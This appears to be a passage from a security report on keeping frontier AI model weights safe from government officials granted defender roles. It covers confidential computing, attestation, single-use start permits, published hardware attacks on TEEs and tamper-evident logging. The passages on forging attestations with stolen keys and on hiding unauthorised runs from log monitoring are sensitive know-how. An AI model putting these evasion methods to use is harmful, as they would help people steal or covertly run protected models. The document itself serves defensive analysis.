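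The program needs the account service's public key to check these signatures, and the company has to prevent anyone from substituting a different key. If the program reads the key from a settings file when it starts, the official can replace the key in that file with their own. The measurement won't change, because it doesn't cover the settings file. The company can prevent this by building the key into the program, which is safe because a public key isn't secret, or by having the KMS send it along with the key to the weights.

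The agency must not control the account service either, because an official who can create accounts or reset passwords would pass the check in the TEE with valid credentials.

Encryption between the customer and the TEE is still necessary, but for a different reason. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two arrangements. In the first, the service provider decrypts each question and forwards it to the TEE. In the second, only the TEE can decrypt the question. In the first, an official who controls the provider's machines could replace a customer's question before the account service signs it, then read the answer on the way back.

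#### Limiting where and how often copies start

If the program checks callers properly, an extra copy is useless to an official without an account. The company should still limit the number of copies. Each one puts readable weights on another machine, perhaps in a building with weaker locks, and gives the official another chance to attack the hardware undisturbed.

An attestation usually identifies the chip that signed it, so the KMS can keep a list of the chips in approved buildings and release the key only to them. This check doesn't detect whether someone has moved a listed chip to another building. When the agency replaces a broken server, it would have to ask the company to add the new chip to the list.

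The KMS can also count copies, but counting alone doesn't help much. Suppose a company needs 200 copies and allows 204 so it can replace failed servers quickly. An official could start the four spares, or shut down one of the 200 and start another in its place without changing the total.

Requiring a permit for each start works better. A scheduling service that only the company controls decides when the company needs another copy of the model and signs a permit that is valid once, for one chip. The KMS then releases the key only to a server that has both a valid attestation and a permit. The agency can install, repair and shut down servers, but cannot start the model on them unless the company agrees. However, the model cannot restart after a power cut until the scheduling service is working again.

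With these measures, the agency cannot run the model using the powers it was given. Even if its director ordered every official to cooperate, they would still lack an account and a permit. This protection depends on the hardware resisting attack, on the program having no serious flaws, and on who signs the approved software.

### A cloud that shuts out its own staff

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has tried since 2017 to run servers that its own employees cannot see inside. Liguori describes the system in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*. Separate hardware handles storage and networking, and nobody can log in to the hypervisor, which AWS has kept small. Employees who maintain a server can only send it commands from a fixed list, none of which can read a customer's data.

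AWS hired NCC Group in late 2022 to review the design, as Redford noted in *Public Report* (2023). According to Liguori, a vice president at AWS, the reviewers confirmed seven claims:

- Employees have no way to log in to the servers underneath customers' virtual machines.
- No administrative command can reach customers' content on those servers.
- Employees have no way to reach content on the servers' own storage or on encrypted network disks.
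- Employees have no way to reach encrypted data that travels over the network.
- Every administrative command requires authentication and authorisation.
- The system logs every use of these commands.
- The servers run only tested and signed software, and no employee can install code on them directly.

NCC Group found "no gaps" in the design that would undermine these claims. This is useful evidence, but AWS paid for the review, and the finished system could contain mistakes even if the design is sound.

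None of the seven claims mentions accelerators. In 2024, AWS told customers that the same protection covered its servers with Nvidia's accelerators and those with Amazon's own (AWSInsider, 2024). *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) repeats the claim for accelerators in general. Its list of evidence for AWS's claims includes only one review by an outside firm, the one from 2023.

AWS has since added a mathematical proof about the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small part of the hypervisor that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. The engine became available in June 2026 on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor (InfoQ, 2026). Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that AWS proved that a virtual machine's data stays hidden from every unauthorised party, whatever sequence of covered commands the engine receives. Testing can check only some of these sequences.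 A computer has checked the proof, which Wilson says is 330,000 lines long.

The proof covers the commands that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, but not yet every part of the engine. It also assumes that the hardware works correctly and that the compiler correctly translates the source code into instructions the processor can run. Saidi says AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the code and the proofs. Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor, so the proof doesn't extend to the accelerators that hold a frontier model's weights.

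AWS employees repair, update and monitor an enormous number of servers under these restrictions, which is good evidence that defenders can do routine maintenance without being able to log in. The restrictions also seem to offer stronger protection than a two-person rule, because a manager cannot order employees to use a command that doesn't exist.

The restrictions apply to AWS's staff, however, not to its customers' administrators. If an AI company makes an official an administrator of its AWS account, the official may be able to log in to the company's virtual machines in the usual way. For this case, AWS offers Nitro Enclaves, sealed areas that even the customer's own administrators cannot look into, and since 2025 it has also offered attestation for virtual machines, according to Wilson. The official could still start a second copy of a sealed program, so the company would need to check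 callers and limit copies here too.

### What it costs

Asad and Grunseid measured how much confidential computing slows down AI models on a server with two Intel processors and eight B200 accelerators. They ran each test once with the protection on and once with it off, using the same disks, models and accelerators.

| Test | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B on one accelerator, modified software | Under 1% in most tests |
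| MiniMax-M2.7 on four accelerators, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight accelerators, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight accelerators, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B on one accelerator, standard software | 34–39% |
| Training a model with about 43 billion parameters on eight accelerators | 11% |
| Training a model with 41 billion parameters on eight accelerators | 13% |
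| The same training with less precise numbers | 24% |

MiniMax-M2.7 has 229 billion parameters. With a 3% slowdown, a company with 1,000 servers would need about 31 more to do the same work.

The large slowdown with standard software comes mostly from communication between the processor and the accelerator. Each command to the accelerator takes about 16 microseconds with the protection on and 3.5 with it off. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each round of tokens, so the protection added 2.3 milliseconds to the 4.5 that a round took without it. Bundling many commands into one removes most of this delay, and so does letting the accelerator start its next calculation before it has finished returning the previous result.

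With several accelerators, encrypting the traffic between them also takes time, and software cannot remove this delay. It matters most while the model processes a question, so the slowdown is larger for short answers than for long ones. Loading the weights is about fifteen times slower but happens only when a server starts.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the overhead looks low, although they also published the unfavourable results. They did not test whether the protection works or measure how long attestation takes. They ran all their tests on one machine, and the largest model had 397 billion parameters, probably fewer than some frontier models have.

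A model that needs several machines may slow down more. Accelerators in different machines can normally send data to each other directly, but NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid expect a new hardware standard to allow direct transfers, but it was not yet available on their equipment. Google's TEEs on its own accelerators already work across several machines. According to Google, each machine checks the others' attestations and encrypts the traffic between them, but this description doesn't include how much the model slows down.

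The protection also disables the tools that show in detail what an accelerator is doing, because they could reveal secret data. This makes it even harder for defenders to find an intruder inside a TEE.

### Use in late 2026, and the gap in research

Outsiders cannot easily tell how many frontier companies protect their weights this way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic published design principles, not a description of the servers that run Claude. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere ranked the most important work in AI security. Putting confidential computing into practice came fourth, and building a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. They probably would not have ranked confidential computing so high if the leading companies had already put it fully into practice. Several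 of the paper's authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security services to AI companies.

Google's Private AI Compute is a large system of this kind that runs AI models in the cloud for people's phones. It is meant to keep users' data as private as if the phone had processed it, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). Google says administrators cannot get into the programs on its sealed accelerators. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days on a review that covered those accelerators but excluded a part of the system based on AMD processors. The system shows that a leading AI company can seal a service with many users, but not that Google protects the weights of its best models from its own staff everywhere else they are stored or used.

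Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to inference and leave out training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and research into how models work. Inference suits a TEE because the inference program rarely changes. A company can examine the program carefully, approve one measurement of it and use that measurement for months.

A large training run could work in a similar way, since the company also runs much the same program for weeks. At the 13% slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured, a 90-day run would take about 12 days longer. But frontier training uses thousands of accelerators in many machines, and the slow connections between machines could make the slowdown much larger. Fine-tuning could also use an approved program if researchers change only the training data and not the code.

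Research is much harder to secure this way. A researcher may write a new program several times a day, and each version has a different measurement. If someone has to approve every version, the work becomes very slow. The company could instead approve a general program that runs whatever code the researcher types. Attestation would then confirm that the approved program was running, but this would provide little assurance, because the researcher could type code that copies the weights.

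Some research also requires direct access to the numbers inside a model. To study how a model produces its answers, researchers record its intermediate results, change some of them and see how the answers change. The company could build approved tools for the most common experiments and limit how much data the tools return, but researchers would still want to try experiments that nobody had planned for.

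Many companies will therefore probably keep the same weights on both sealed servers for customers and ordinary machines for research for some years. An agency with administrator's rights over the research machines could copy the weights from them, however well the company had sealed the customer servers. The company can let officials maintain the sealed servers but limit them to observing and stopping activity on the research machines. Company staff would then have to handle the rest of the defence of the research machines, which may be the ones a foreign intelligence service would most like to reach.

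## Physical access to the hardware

An official who administers a server remotely can only send it commands, and a chip maker can design the hardware to ignore the dangerous ones. An official who inspects servers, guards the building or checks deliveries can touch the hardware itself. These officials are harder to stop from running the models, because a TEE depends on secrets stored inside chips, and they can handle the chips.

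Each processor has a secret built in at the factory, and it derives the key that signs its attestations from that secret. It uses another key to encrypt whatever the TEE writes to main memory. That memory sits on separate boards that plug into slots, so someone with access to the slots can tap the connection that carries the encrypted data.

### Four attacks published in 2025 and 2026

Three of the attacks use an *interposer*, a small device that fits between a memory board and its slot, and they exploit the same weakness. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that server processors encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value every time, as long as the key doesn't change. Someone watching the connection can therefore recognise repeated data and use the repetitions to work out secrets. The processor also doesn't detect when someone replaces an encrypted value with an older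 one, which is called replay.

*WireTap* describes a passive attack, which reads data without altering it. SecurityWeek reported that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used it against SGX, an Intel TEE that protects part of a program. They extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

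*Battering RAM* uses a device that redirects the processor to memory addresses the attacker controls, which lets the attacker corrupt or replay encrypted data. The researchers say the device turns malicious "with just a flip of a switch" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025), so a check when the server starts could miss it. Intel and AMD issued software fixes after the same team's BadRAM attack in 2024, but KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works, says the new attack still works because the weakness is in the hardware.

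*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extends WireTap to DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. The researchers built their device from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons, though earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They took attestation keys from Intel machines that had every security update. A feature in AMD's newest processors hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but not from a device on the memory connection. The attack also requires control of the operating system's kernel (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025).

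The *BadFuse* attack needs no physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used it against AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first to support the company's SEV-SNP TEE. They used a flaw in the start-up code to run their own firmware, then extracted the built-in secret. AMD had blocked programs from reading the fuses that protect the secret, but not from writing to them.

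| Attack | Hardware tested | Access needed | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Memory slots | Under $1,000 | An attestation key | SecurityWeek |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Memory slots, for a limited time | Under €50 | Secret data from inside the TEE | KU Leuven |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX (which protects whole virtual machines), and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Memory slots and the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program in an AMD TEE | Chuang and colleagues |
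| BadFuse | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | Remote control of the server and its firmware | None | The secret behind all the chip's attestation keys | Shen and Qin |

BadFuse undermines the usual remedy for a flaw in a TEE, which is to update the firmware. An AMD processor derives a different attestation key for each firmware version, so a key stolen under an old version should be useless once the company requires a newer one. But someone who has the processor's built-in secret can derive the keys for every version. An official who only updates firmware remotely may have enough access to do this, so a company should keep its weights off Milan processors.

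### What a stolen attestation key allows

Suppose an official has stolen an attestation key from one of the company's processors and has a copy of the encrypted weights. The official writes a false attestation on an ordinary computer, saying that the computer is running the company's approved program in a TEE. The official adds their own public key to the attestation and signs it with the stolen key.

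The signature is valid and the measurement is on the approved list, so the KMS encrypts the weights' decryption key with the official's public key and sends it. The official can now decrypt the weights and run the model on any suitable machine without using the company's program, which would have refused questions from someone without an account.

Several working services have failed in a similar way. According to The Hacker News (2025), the WireTap researchers explained that an attacker with a stolen key can "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while reading the customer's data. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency system, could take its secrets and trade ahead of its users without anyone noticing.

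Better protection for Intel's attestation keys would not be enough. On a cryptocurrency network called Secret, the same researchers extracted a program's own private key from the TEE instead of the attestation key, and this gave them the master key for the whole network. If an AI company's servers decrypt weights on the main processor, the key to the weights is also in that processor's memory, and an official might be able to extract it the same way.

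Single-use permits limit what the official can do with a stolen key. If the KMS requires a new permit for each start, the official has to intercept one meant for the processor whose key they stole. The real server then fails to start, which the company may notice. But the official needs to succeed only once, because the company cannot take back a decrypted copy.

### Which results apply to accelerators

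None of the four attacks broke into an accelerator. The results apply to NVIDIA's confidential computing only through the processor that controls the accelerator.

A KMS that releases a key to an NVIDIA server checks two documents, one signed by the processor and one by the accelerator, as Asad and Grunseid describe for Intel's TDX. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's document and paired it with a genuine NVIDIA document from a different computer, so they did not need the accelerator's signing key. Two applications accepted the pair, although they were running on a computer without TEE protection.

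NVIDIA's protection requires a TEE on the main processor. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain that the virtual machine in this TEE has full rights to configure the accelerator, so anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also undermines the accelerator's protection. They studied the older H100 accelerator and had to infer much of its design from patents and intercepted messages, because NVIDIA publishes few details. Few outsiders can therefore say how well the accelerator would resist a direct attack.

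Such an attack would be difficult. An accelerator's memory is in the same package as the chip, under protective layers and dense wiring, and anyone who opens the package to probe it will probably destroy it. That risk would deter a dishonest official with one chance at a live machine, but an agency could buy the same model of accelerator and practise on it.

Sources disagree about whether an attacker who reached the accelerator's memory would find the weights encrypted. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that they are unencrypted on both NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the newer Blackwell generation, where the hardware only controls which programs may read the memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about the H100 but states that Blackwell's B100 adds memory encryption. At the time, no cloud provider offered the B100 with confidential computing, so this claim was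 hard to test. The cautious assumption is that someone who reached the memory could read the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues recommend that the accelerator control its own protection, which would make it much less exposed to a compromised processor. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require a trusted processor. Blackwell still relies on the processor's TEE to isolate its memory and check its code.

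### Is physical attack out of scope?

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges that the research covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the newer Xeon 6, but states that the company still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. BadFuse, by contrast, uses only software. AMD acknowledged the start-up flaw, asked the researchers to keep it secret until 12 May 2026, and issued a security brief.

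The reply fairly describes what the makers sell. Their threat models have always excluded physical attacks, as Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) points out, so they never promised to stop an interposer. The reply also makes sense for many customers. If a business rents a server in a well-guarded data centre, an attacker has to get past the guards before attaching anything.

Makers of trusted execution environments (TEEs) assume that someone trustworthy controls the room. That assumption fails for an AI company whose guards come from the agency it wants to exclude. If the agency controls the room, the TEE keeps the agency out only as long as the agency behaves well. Chuang and colleagues found the same mistake in cryptocurrency networks, which used TEEs so that nobody would have to trust the people operating the machines, even though those people could open the machines.

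A company can reasonably argue that careful vetting would stop one dishonest inspector from bringing such equipment into the building, though the argument is weaker now that the equipment costs under $1,000 and fits in a memory slot. Vetting individuals does not address an agency acting as a whole, which could have afforded even the $170,000 version. The agency would need time alone with one of the company's approved processors, and a job guarding or repairing servers may provide that.

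### Binding attestation to known machines and places

Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, proposes a signed version of the KMS's list of approved chips. The organisation signs a certificate containing the identification number of each processor it owns. Checking the certificate adds about 5 milliseconds, and the organisation can cancel it without waiting for the chip maker.

Chip makers offer similar schemes, but each works only on its maker's own processors. AMD's scheme ties attestations to a cloud provider registered with AMD, and Intel's lets the owner of a machine sign for it. Both also rely on the secrets in the processor. Shen and Qin note that AMD delivers its cloud providers' keys using each chip's own attestation key.

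These schemes stop someone who attacks a processor bought elsewhere, but not someone who takes the key from a processor on the company's list, because the forged attestation then carries an approved number. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, the access a government inspector would have.

Similarly, evidence of a server's location can show that it is in the right building, but not who is standing next to it.

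### Racks, alarms and escorts

A locked rack keeps officials away from the memory slots as long as they don't have the key. If the agency guards the building, the company can put it in charge of the fence and outer doors but give server room keys only to its own staff, so that the agency can't reach the machines.

Racks can also block side channels. Gu and colleagues list earlier work on one of these, the electromagnetic signals that NVIDIA chips give off. Thiergart and colleagues require metal-shielded racks for servers that hold the most sensitive weights. The shielding must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The shielding doesn't help once someone opens the door to work on a server.

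The draft standard calls for accelerators that detect when someone is opening them and possibly erase their secrets, but describes it as uncertain whether such accelerators will be available in time. This tamper detection would protect the accelerator but not the main processor's memory slots, where all three interposer attacks took place. The company could put its own sensors on the server's case.

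Alarms are useful only if someone other than the attacker responds quickly. The government rules that the standard draws on allow five minutes for a response in rooms where secret material lies outside a safe. Schneier on Security describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, which presumably leaves out the preparation. The agency's own guards could ignore the alarms if they were the ones monitoring them, so the sensors should alert company staff and make the KMS refuse keys to that server until someone from the company has examined it.

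Visits with two escorts work best if the officials don't touch anything. A company technician can open the server, remove parts and hold them up for the officials to look at. If an official does the work instead, an escort has to spot a small device as the official puts it into a slot, possibly after hours of watching routine work. Two escorts are better than one, but both must work for the company.

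The company can also separate physical work from software administration. Since TEE.fail requires access to both the memory slots and the operating system, an agency that inspects hardware should not administer the servers' software. An inspector might still take a processor away and install it in a server that the agency controls, so the company should count its processors after every visit and cancel the certificate of any that leaves the building.

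### Memory encryption that resists replay

A better memory design would remove the weakness that all three interposer attacks exploit, and Intel once made one. Its earlier version of SGX for personal computers changed the encryption with every write, so writing the same data twice produced different ciphertext. It could also detect replay. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel dropped these protections to increase the protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

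Intel has indicated that it cannot fix existing processors with an update. New chips take years to design, and Sakurai considers waiting for them unrealistic. A chip maker could perhaps protect a small area of memory in the old way and keep only keys there, since a typical key takes 32 bytes. That would be enough if the accelerators decrypted the weights themselves, but if the weights passed through the main processor in readable form, the rest of the memory would still need protection. Even the best memory encryption would not stop an attack like BadFuse, which takes the secret from the processor.

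### Inspecting hardware that is switched off

Officials who examine only new or retired servers never come near a machine with readable weights in its memory.

However, the processor's built-in secret stays in the chip when the server is switched off. An official who was alone with a new processor for an afternoon could extract its attestation key, return the processor, and wait for the company to add it to the approved list. The official could also leave an interposer in a memory slot to use once the server was running.

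The order of steps therefore matters:

1. The officials inspect the hardware.
2. Company staff check the server for anything the officials might have added.
3. They change the attestation keys. Intel processors have a factory reset that Sakurai recommends for this, and AMD processors derive new keys after a firmware update that raises their security version.
4. They add the processor to the approved list and lock the server in its rack.
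5. The KMS releases the key to the weights for the first time.

The third step fails if the official has the built-in secret itself, as BadFuse showed for Milan.

A safer approach is to let officials examine a sample of the hardware and to keep that sample out of service permanently. The officials could then use methods that damage the sample, in addition to the X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests that Thiergart and colleagues recommend. The company should choose the sample at random after delivery, so that nobody knows in advance which machines the officials will see.

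Inspecting a sample of machines is likely to detect widespread tampering but unlikely to detect a single altered machine. Suppose the company receives 1,000 servers and officials take 50 apart. If someone has tampered with 100 servers, the chance of finding at least one of them is more than 99%, but if only one has been altered, the chance of finding it is 5%.

If the officials suspect a server that is already in use, company staff can move its work elsewhere, remove it from the approved list, and switch it off. The officials can then treat it as old hardware and keep it. They may miss a device that can be detected only while the server is running, for example by its radio signals. Company staff could look for such a device by running the server with a harmless model in place of the real one.

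### Undisclosed flaws and influence over suppliers

An intelligence agency may know more than has been published. For example, a 2021 AMD security bulletin listed the start-up flaw used in BadFuse but gave no technical details, and nobody published a way to exploit it until Shen and Qin did in 2026. Anyone who worked out the details earlier could have had a head start of several years. Whether an agency did so is conjecture.

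The evidence is firmer that agencies keep flaws secret and interfere with suppliers. In 2017 the White House published a policy under which agencies may withhold some flaws from manufacturers for intelligence purposes. An NSA document that journalists published in 2014, after Snowden's leak, describes how staff intercepted network equipment on its way to customers and installed surveillance devices in it. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened encryption machines to other governments for decades.

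It is still conjecture that the NSA can break the TEEs that AI companies use, or that any state has altered an AI accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues take the possibility of altered chips seriously because someone who can change a chip during manufacture can add a back door that bypasses every other protection. An inspector who compares the chip with the maker's drawings won't find the change if the maker agreed to it.

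The standard usually protects against an untrustworthy supplier by requiring more than one. Every link between buildings must have two encryption devices from different suppliers, following the NSA's "Rule of Two". Using multiple suppliers is harder with processors and accelerators, because only a few companies make them and each server depends on both kinds of chip.

The company can still make a secret processor flaw less useful, because someone who obtains the key to the weights through the flaw also needs a copy of the encrypted files. An agency that inspects the hardware should therefore have no access to the storage, and a cap on outbound data would slow anyone copying the files over the network.

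## Logging: detecting use that was not prevented

Locks, split keys and sealed hardware may fail, so a company also needs a way to find out when a defender has run the model. It usually relies on logs, the records that computers keep of what people and programs do. Even a complete log does not stop a defender from getting an answer from the model, and the company cannot take that answer back.

Published guidance on protecting weights concentrates on prevention. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists six controls for the weights of a deployed model, and each restricts access, encrypts the weights or keeps them on secure servers. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues adapts ten families of NIST controls but not yet the family on audit records, presumably because a company can set up logs faster than it can construct a building.

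### When a log deters

A log can still stop an official who expects to be caught. This depends on four conditions:

1. The system records the act.
2. The record survives.
3. Someone independent of the official reads it in time.
4. A consequence follows.

An official who knows that one of these conditions will fail has little to fear. If each of the four held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together only 41% of the time.

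Systems rarely record everything. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) accepts that an organisation may leave some logging switched off, such as a record of every file access, because it would slow the system down. Some devices keep few records. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the security firm Mandiant's investigations in 2025, describes intruders who hid in network equipment that had little storage and could not run security software, so investigators often had little evidence.

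Even if a system logs use, someone may later erase the logs. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes intruders who cleared system logs and disguised their changes to files, which made it nearly impossible to work out when they had stolen data.

The last two conditions are the hardest to meet when an agency acts as a whole. Its director can order staff to run the model, tell the agency's own reviewers to ignore it and protect the staff involved. Someone outside the agency must then read the log, and the consequences must fall on the agency itself. The company could end the partnership, complain to Congress or go to court. An agency that badly wants a model during a dispute may accept those consequences, so a log is more likely to deter one dishonest official than a whole agency.

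### The records that a run leaves

Running a model leaves traces in several systems, which different teams usually look after.

| Record | What it shows | How a run could escape notice | Usual administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key requests | Which server asked for the key to the weights, when, and whether the KMS released it | Using a server that already has the key | Key management team |
| Attestation checks | Which software and chip made the request | Using a server that already has the key | Key management team |
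| Job scheduling | Which programs the company ordered to run on which servers | Starting the program by hand | Server administrators |
| Accelerator use | How hard each accelerator is working | Using a server that is already busy | Server administrators |
| Power | How much electricity each rack draws | Using a server that is already busy | Building staff |
| Network traffic | Which machines connected, when, and how much data they sent | Hiding among customers' traffic | Network security team |
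| Prompts and outputs | The questions, the answers and the account | Sending questions straight to the server, if the log is kept on the website | Team that runs the service |

A government defender who maintained servers, guarded the building and monitored the network could end up administering four of the seven logs: job scheduling, accelerator use, power and network traffic. An agency that also managed keys would administer six.

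These records identify accounts and machines, not the people using them. NIST suggests comparing logins with records of physical access. If an engineer's account logs in at a terminal inside the data centre on a day when the engineer's badge opened no doors, somebody else probably used the account.

### When the security team runs the monitoring system

Large companies usually copy their logs to one central system, where the security team searches them for signs of an attack. This helps the team follow an intruder who leaves only a few entries on each machine. It also means that people with some of the widest access, such as Snowden had at the NSA, may run the system meant to monitor them.

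Suppose an official who administers the central system wants to secretly start an extra copy of the model. If the official deleted the log entry afterwards, someone might notice the gap. It would be safer for the official to mark the server as under repair beforehand, so that the alert goes to the official's own team, which closes it as a false alarm. The log remains complete, but nobody outside the team has a reason to look at it.

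NIST recognises the conflict, and warns that administrators who are themselves under audit may block logging or alter the records. Its catalogue offers seven ways to protect records:

- *AU-9(1):* write them to media that the hardware can write only once, such as recordable discs.
- *AU-9(2):* store them on a physically separate system.
- *AU-9(3):* use cryptography to protect them against changes.
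- *AU-9(4):* let only some administrators manage the logging.
- *AU-9(5):* require two people to approve moving or deleting records.
- *AU-9(6):* give chosen administrators permission to read records but not change them.
- *AU-9(7):* store them on a machine with a different operating system from the one under audit.

A related control, AU-5, requires an alert when logging fails.

An agency could satisfy all seven and still control the log, for instance by putting one official in charge of the servers and another in charge of the records. For the log to detect use by the agency as a whole, the company has to keep the records on machines that no official administers. The agency can have a read-only copy with login tokens removed.

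The company should not be the only keeper of the records either, because in a dispute the agency could accuse it of inventing an entry. NIST allows another organisation to review the records when the owner cannot, and an outside auditor could take this role. The auditor doesn't need to store the whole log to detect changes to it.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A tamper-evident log makes later changes to its entries detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short number called a hash. The measurement of the software in a TEE is one such hash.

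In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash depends on both the entry and the previous hash. For example, a log might list the servers that received the key to the weights. A toy hash function for this log could multiply the previous hash by 10, add the server's number, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Entry | Key released to | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Server 17 | 0 + 17 = 17 | 17 |
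| 2 | Server 52 | 170 + 52 = 222 | 28 |
| 3 | Server 90 | 280 + 90 = 370 | 79 |
| 4 | Server 23 | 790 + 23 = 813 | 37 |

The company sends the last hash, 37, to the auditor. Later, an official who misused server 90 changes the third entry to server 17. The third hash becomes 6 and the fourth becomes 83. If the official deletes the entry instead, the log ends in 12. Either way, the auditor can recalculate the chain and see that it no longer ends in 37.

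The toy function is easy to cheat, because the official could restore the 37 by also changing the fourth entry to server 74. A typical real hash has 256 binary digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a false entry that produces the right hash.

The official can also recalculate every hash from the altered entry onward, which makes the log consistent again. Only a comparison with the auditor's copy of the 37 hashes then reveals the change, so the company must send the auditor each new hash before an administrator has time to alter the log.

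To check one entry in a chain, the auditor has to recalculate every hash that follows it. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs. H stands for a real hash function:

```
               root = H(P, Q)
              /              \
      P = H(A, B)          Q = H(C, D)
      /        \           /        \
 A = H(17)  B = H(52)  C = H(90)  D = H(23)
```

The auditor keeps only the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the log's operator supplies that entry, D, and P. The auditor calculates C from the entry, Q from C and D, and the root from P and Q, then compares the result with the stored root.

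An auditor can also use the tree to confirm that old entries have not changed as the log grew. When the log had two entries, its root was P. After two more entries are added, the operator supplies Q, and the auditor checks that P and Q together produce the new root. If the operator had altered either of the first two entries, this check would fail.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a log on such trees. To prove that one event was present in a log of 80 million, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes. The prototype could record 1,750 events per second on one processor core. If a company had 12,500 servers and each requested a key once a day, the prototype could record a day's requests in about seven seconds.

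Their design allows for a log operator who is dishonest from the beginning, but it requires at least one honest auditor. A dishonest operator might show one version of the log to the company and another to the auditor, so the two must compare the roots they receive. The same kind of tree can hold a public list of the software a company has approved.

An older method protects less against a government defender. In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, Schneier and Kelsey (1999) describe a machine that replaces its secret key after every log entry and erases the old one, so an attacker who later captures the machine cannot forge earlier entries undetected. But an official may have administered the machine since it was installed, in which case no entries predate the official's access.

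### Events that never reach the log

If the official prevents the KMS from recording the third of the four key releases, the log lists servers 17, 52 and 23 and ends with the hash 12. Deleting the third release produced the same log, but this time the auditor never received the hash 37. Every check succeeds because nobody has changed anything in the log.

Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that they have to trust the program that reports an event to do so correctly. Their guarantee covers the event only once it is in the log.

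The company can reduce the risk by having the KMS send each record to a log server outside the agency's control and wait for a signed receipt before releasing the key. This works only if the agency cannot change the KMS's software. One of NIST's options, AU-5(4), goes further and shuts a system down when its logging fails. However, a broken log server would prevent the company from starting its model, and anyone who could break the server could do this deliberately.

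The company can also compare records from systems that different people manage. If a server draws full power without a scheduled job or a key request, someone should inspect it. An official who wanted to hide an unauthorized run would have to suppress evidence in each system. None of these records would reveal a stolen copy running in the agency's building.

### How much an official can do before anyone notices

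If a company has 100,000 accelerators in servers of eight, one server is 0.008% of the fleet. A server that generates 5,000 tokens per second across all the questions it is answering can produce 18 million tokens in an hour, or about 24,000 pages at four bytes per token and 3,000 bytes per page.

Google's Mandiant reports that intruders in its 2025 investigations spent a median of 14 days in clients' networks before anyone detected them, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers. These workers typically get hired under false identities, so, like a dishonest defender, they have valid passwords and a reason to be on the network. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden back door, averaged 393 days.

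| Time before detection | Tokens from one server | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 18 million | 24,000 |
| 14 days | 6 billion | 8 million |
| 122 days | 53 billion | 70 million |
| 393 days | 170 billion | 226 million |

The table assumes that the server runs at full speed throughout. Mandiant's figures include only intrusions that were eventually found. They also cover many industries, so an AI company that watches its servers closely could detect an intrusion much sooner. But an official with one urgent question may need the model for only a minute, and even a very good security team would probably notice too late.

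Power use is a poor warning sign at this scale. If customer demand changes the fleet's power use by 1%, the change equals the use of 125 servers, so one extra server would not be noticeable in the total. A meter on each rack is more sensitive, but its readings would look normal if the official used a server that was supposed to be running anyway.

Key requests are a better signal. A server makes one before it produces its first token, so the alert can go out while the weights are still loading. Each request is also a separate event that the company can match with an order to start a server. An unmatched request is as easy to spot among 12,500 requests as among 200. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the KMS to decrypt weights, to help trace illicit use.

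With single-use permits, the KMS would make this comparison before releasing the key, so the company would use the log mainly to detect mistakes in the permit system. Neither the permits nor the log of key requests would reveal an official who sends questions to a server that already has the key. The company could detect this by comparing the number of questions each server answers with the number the account service has approved.

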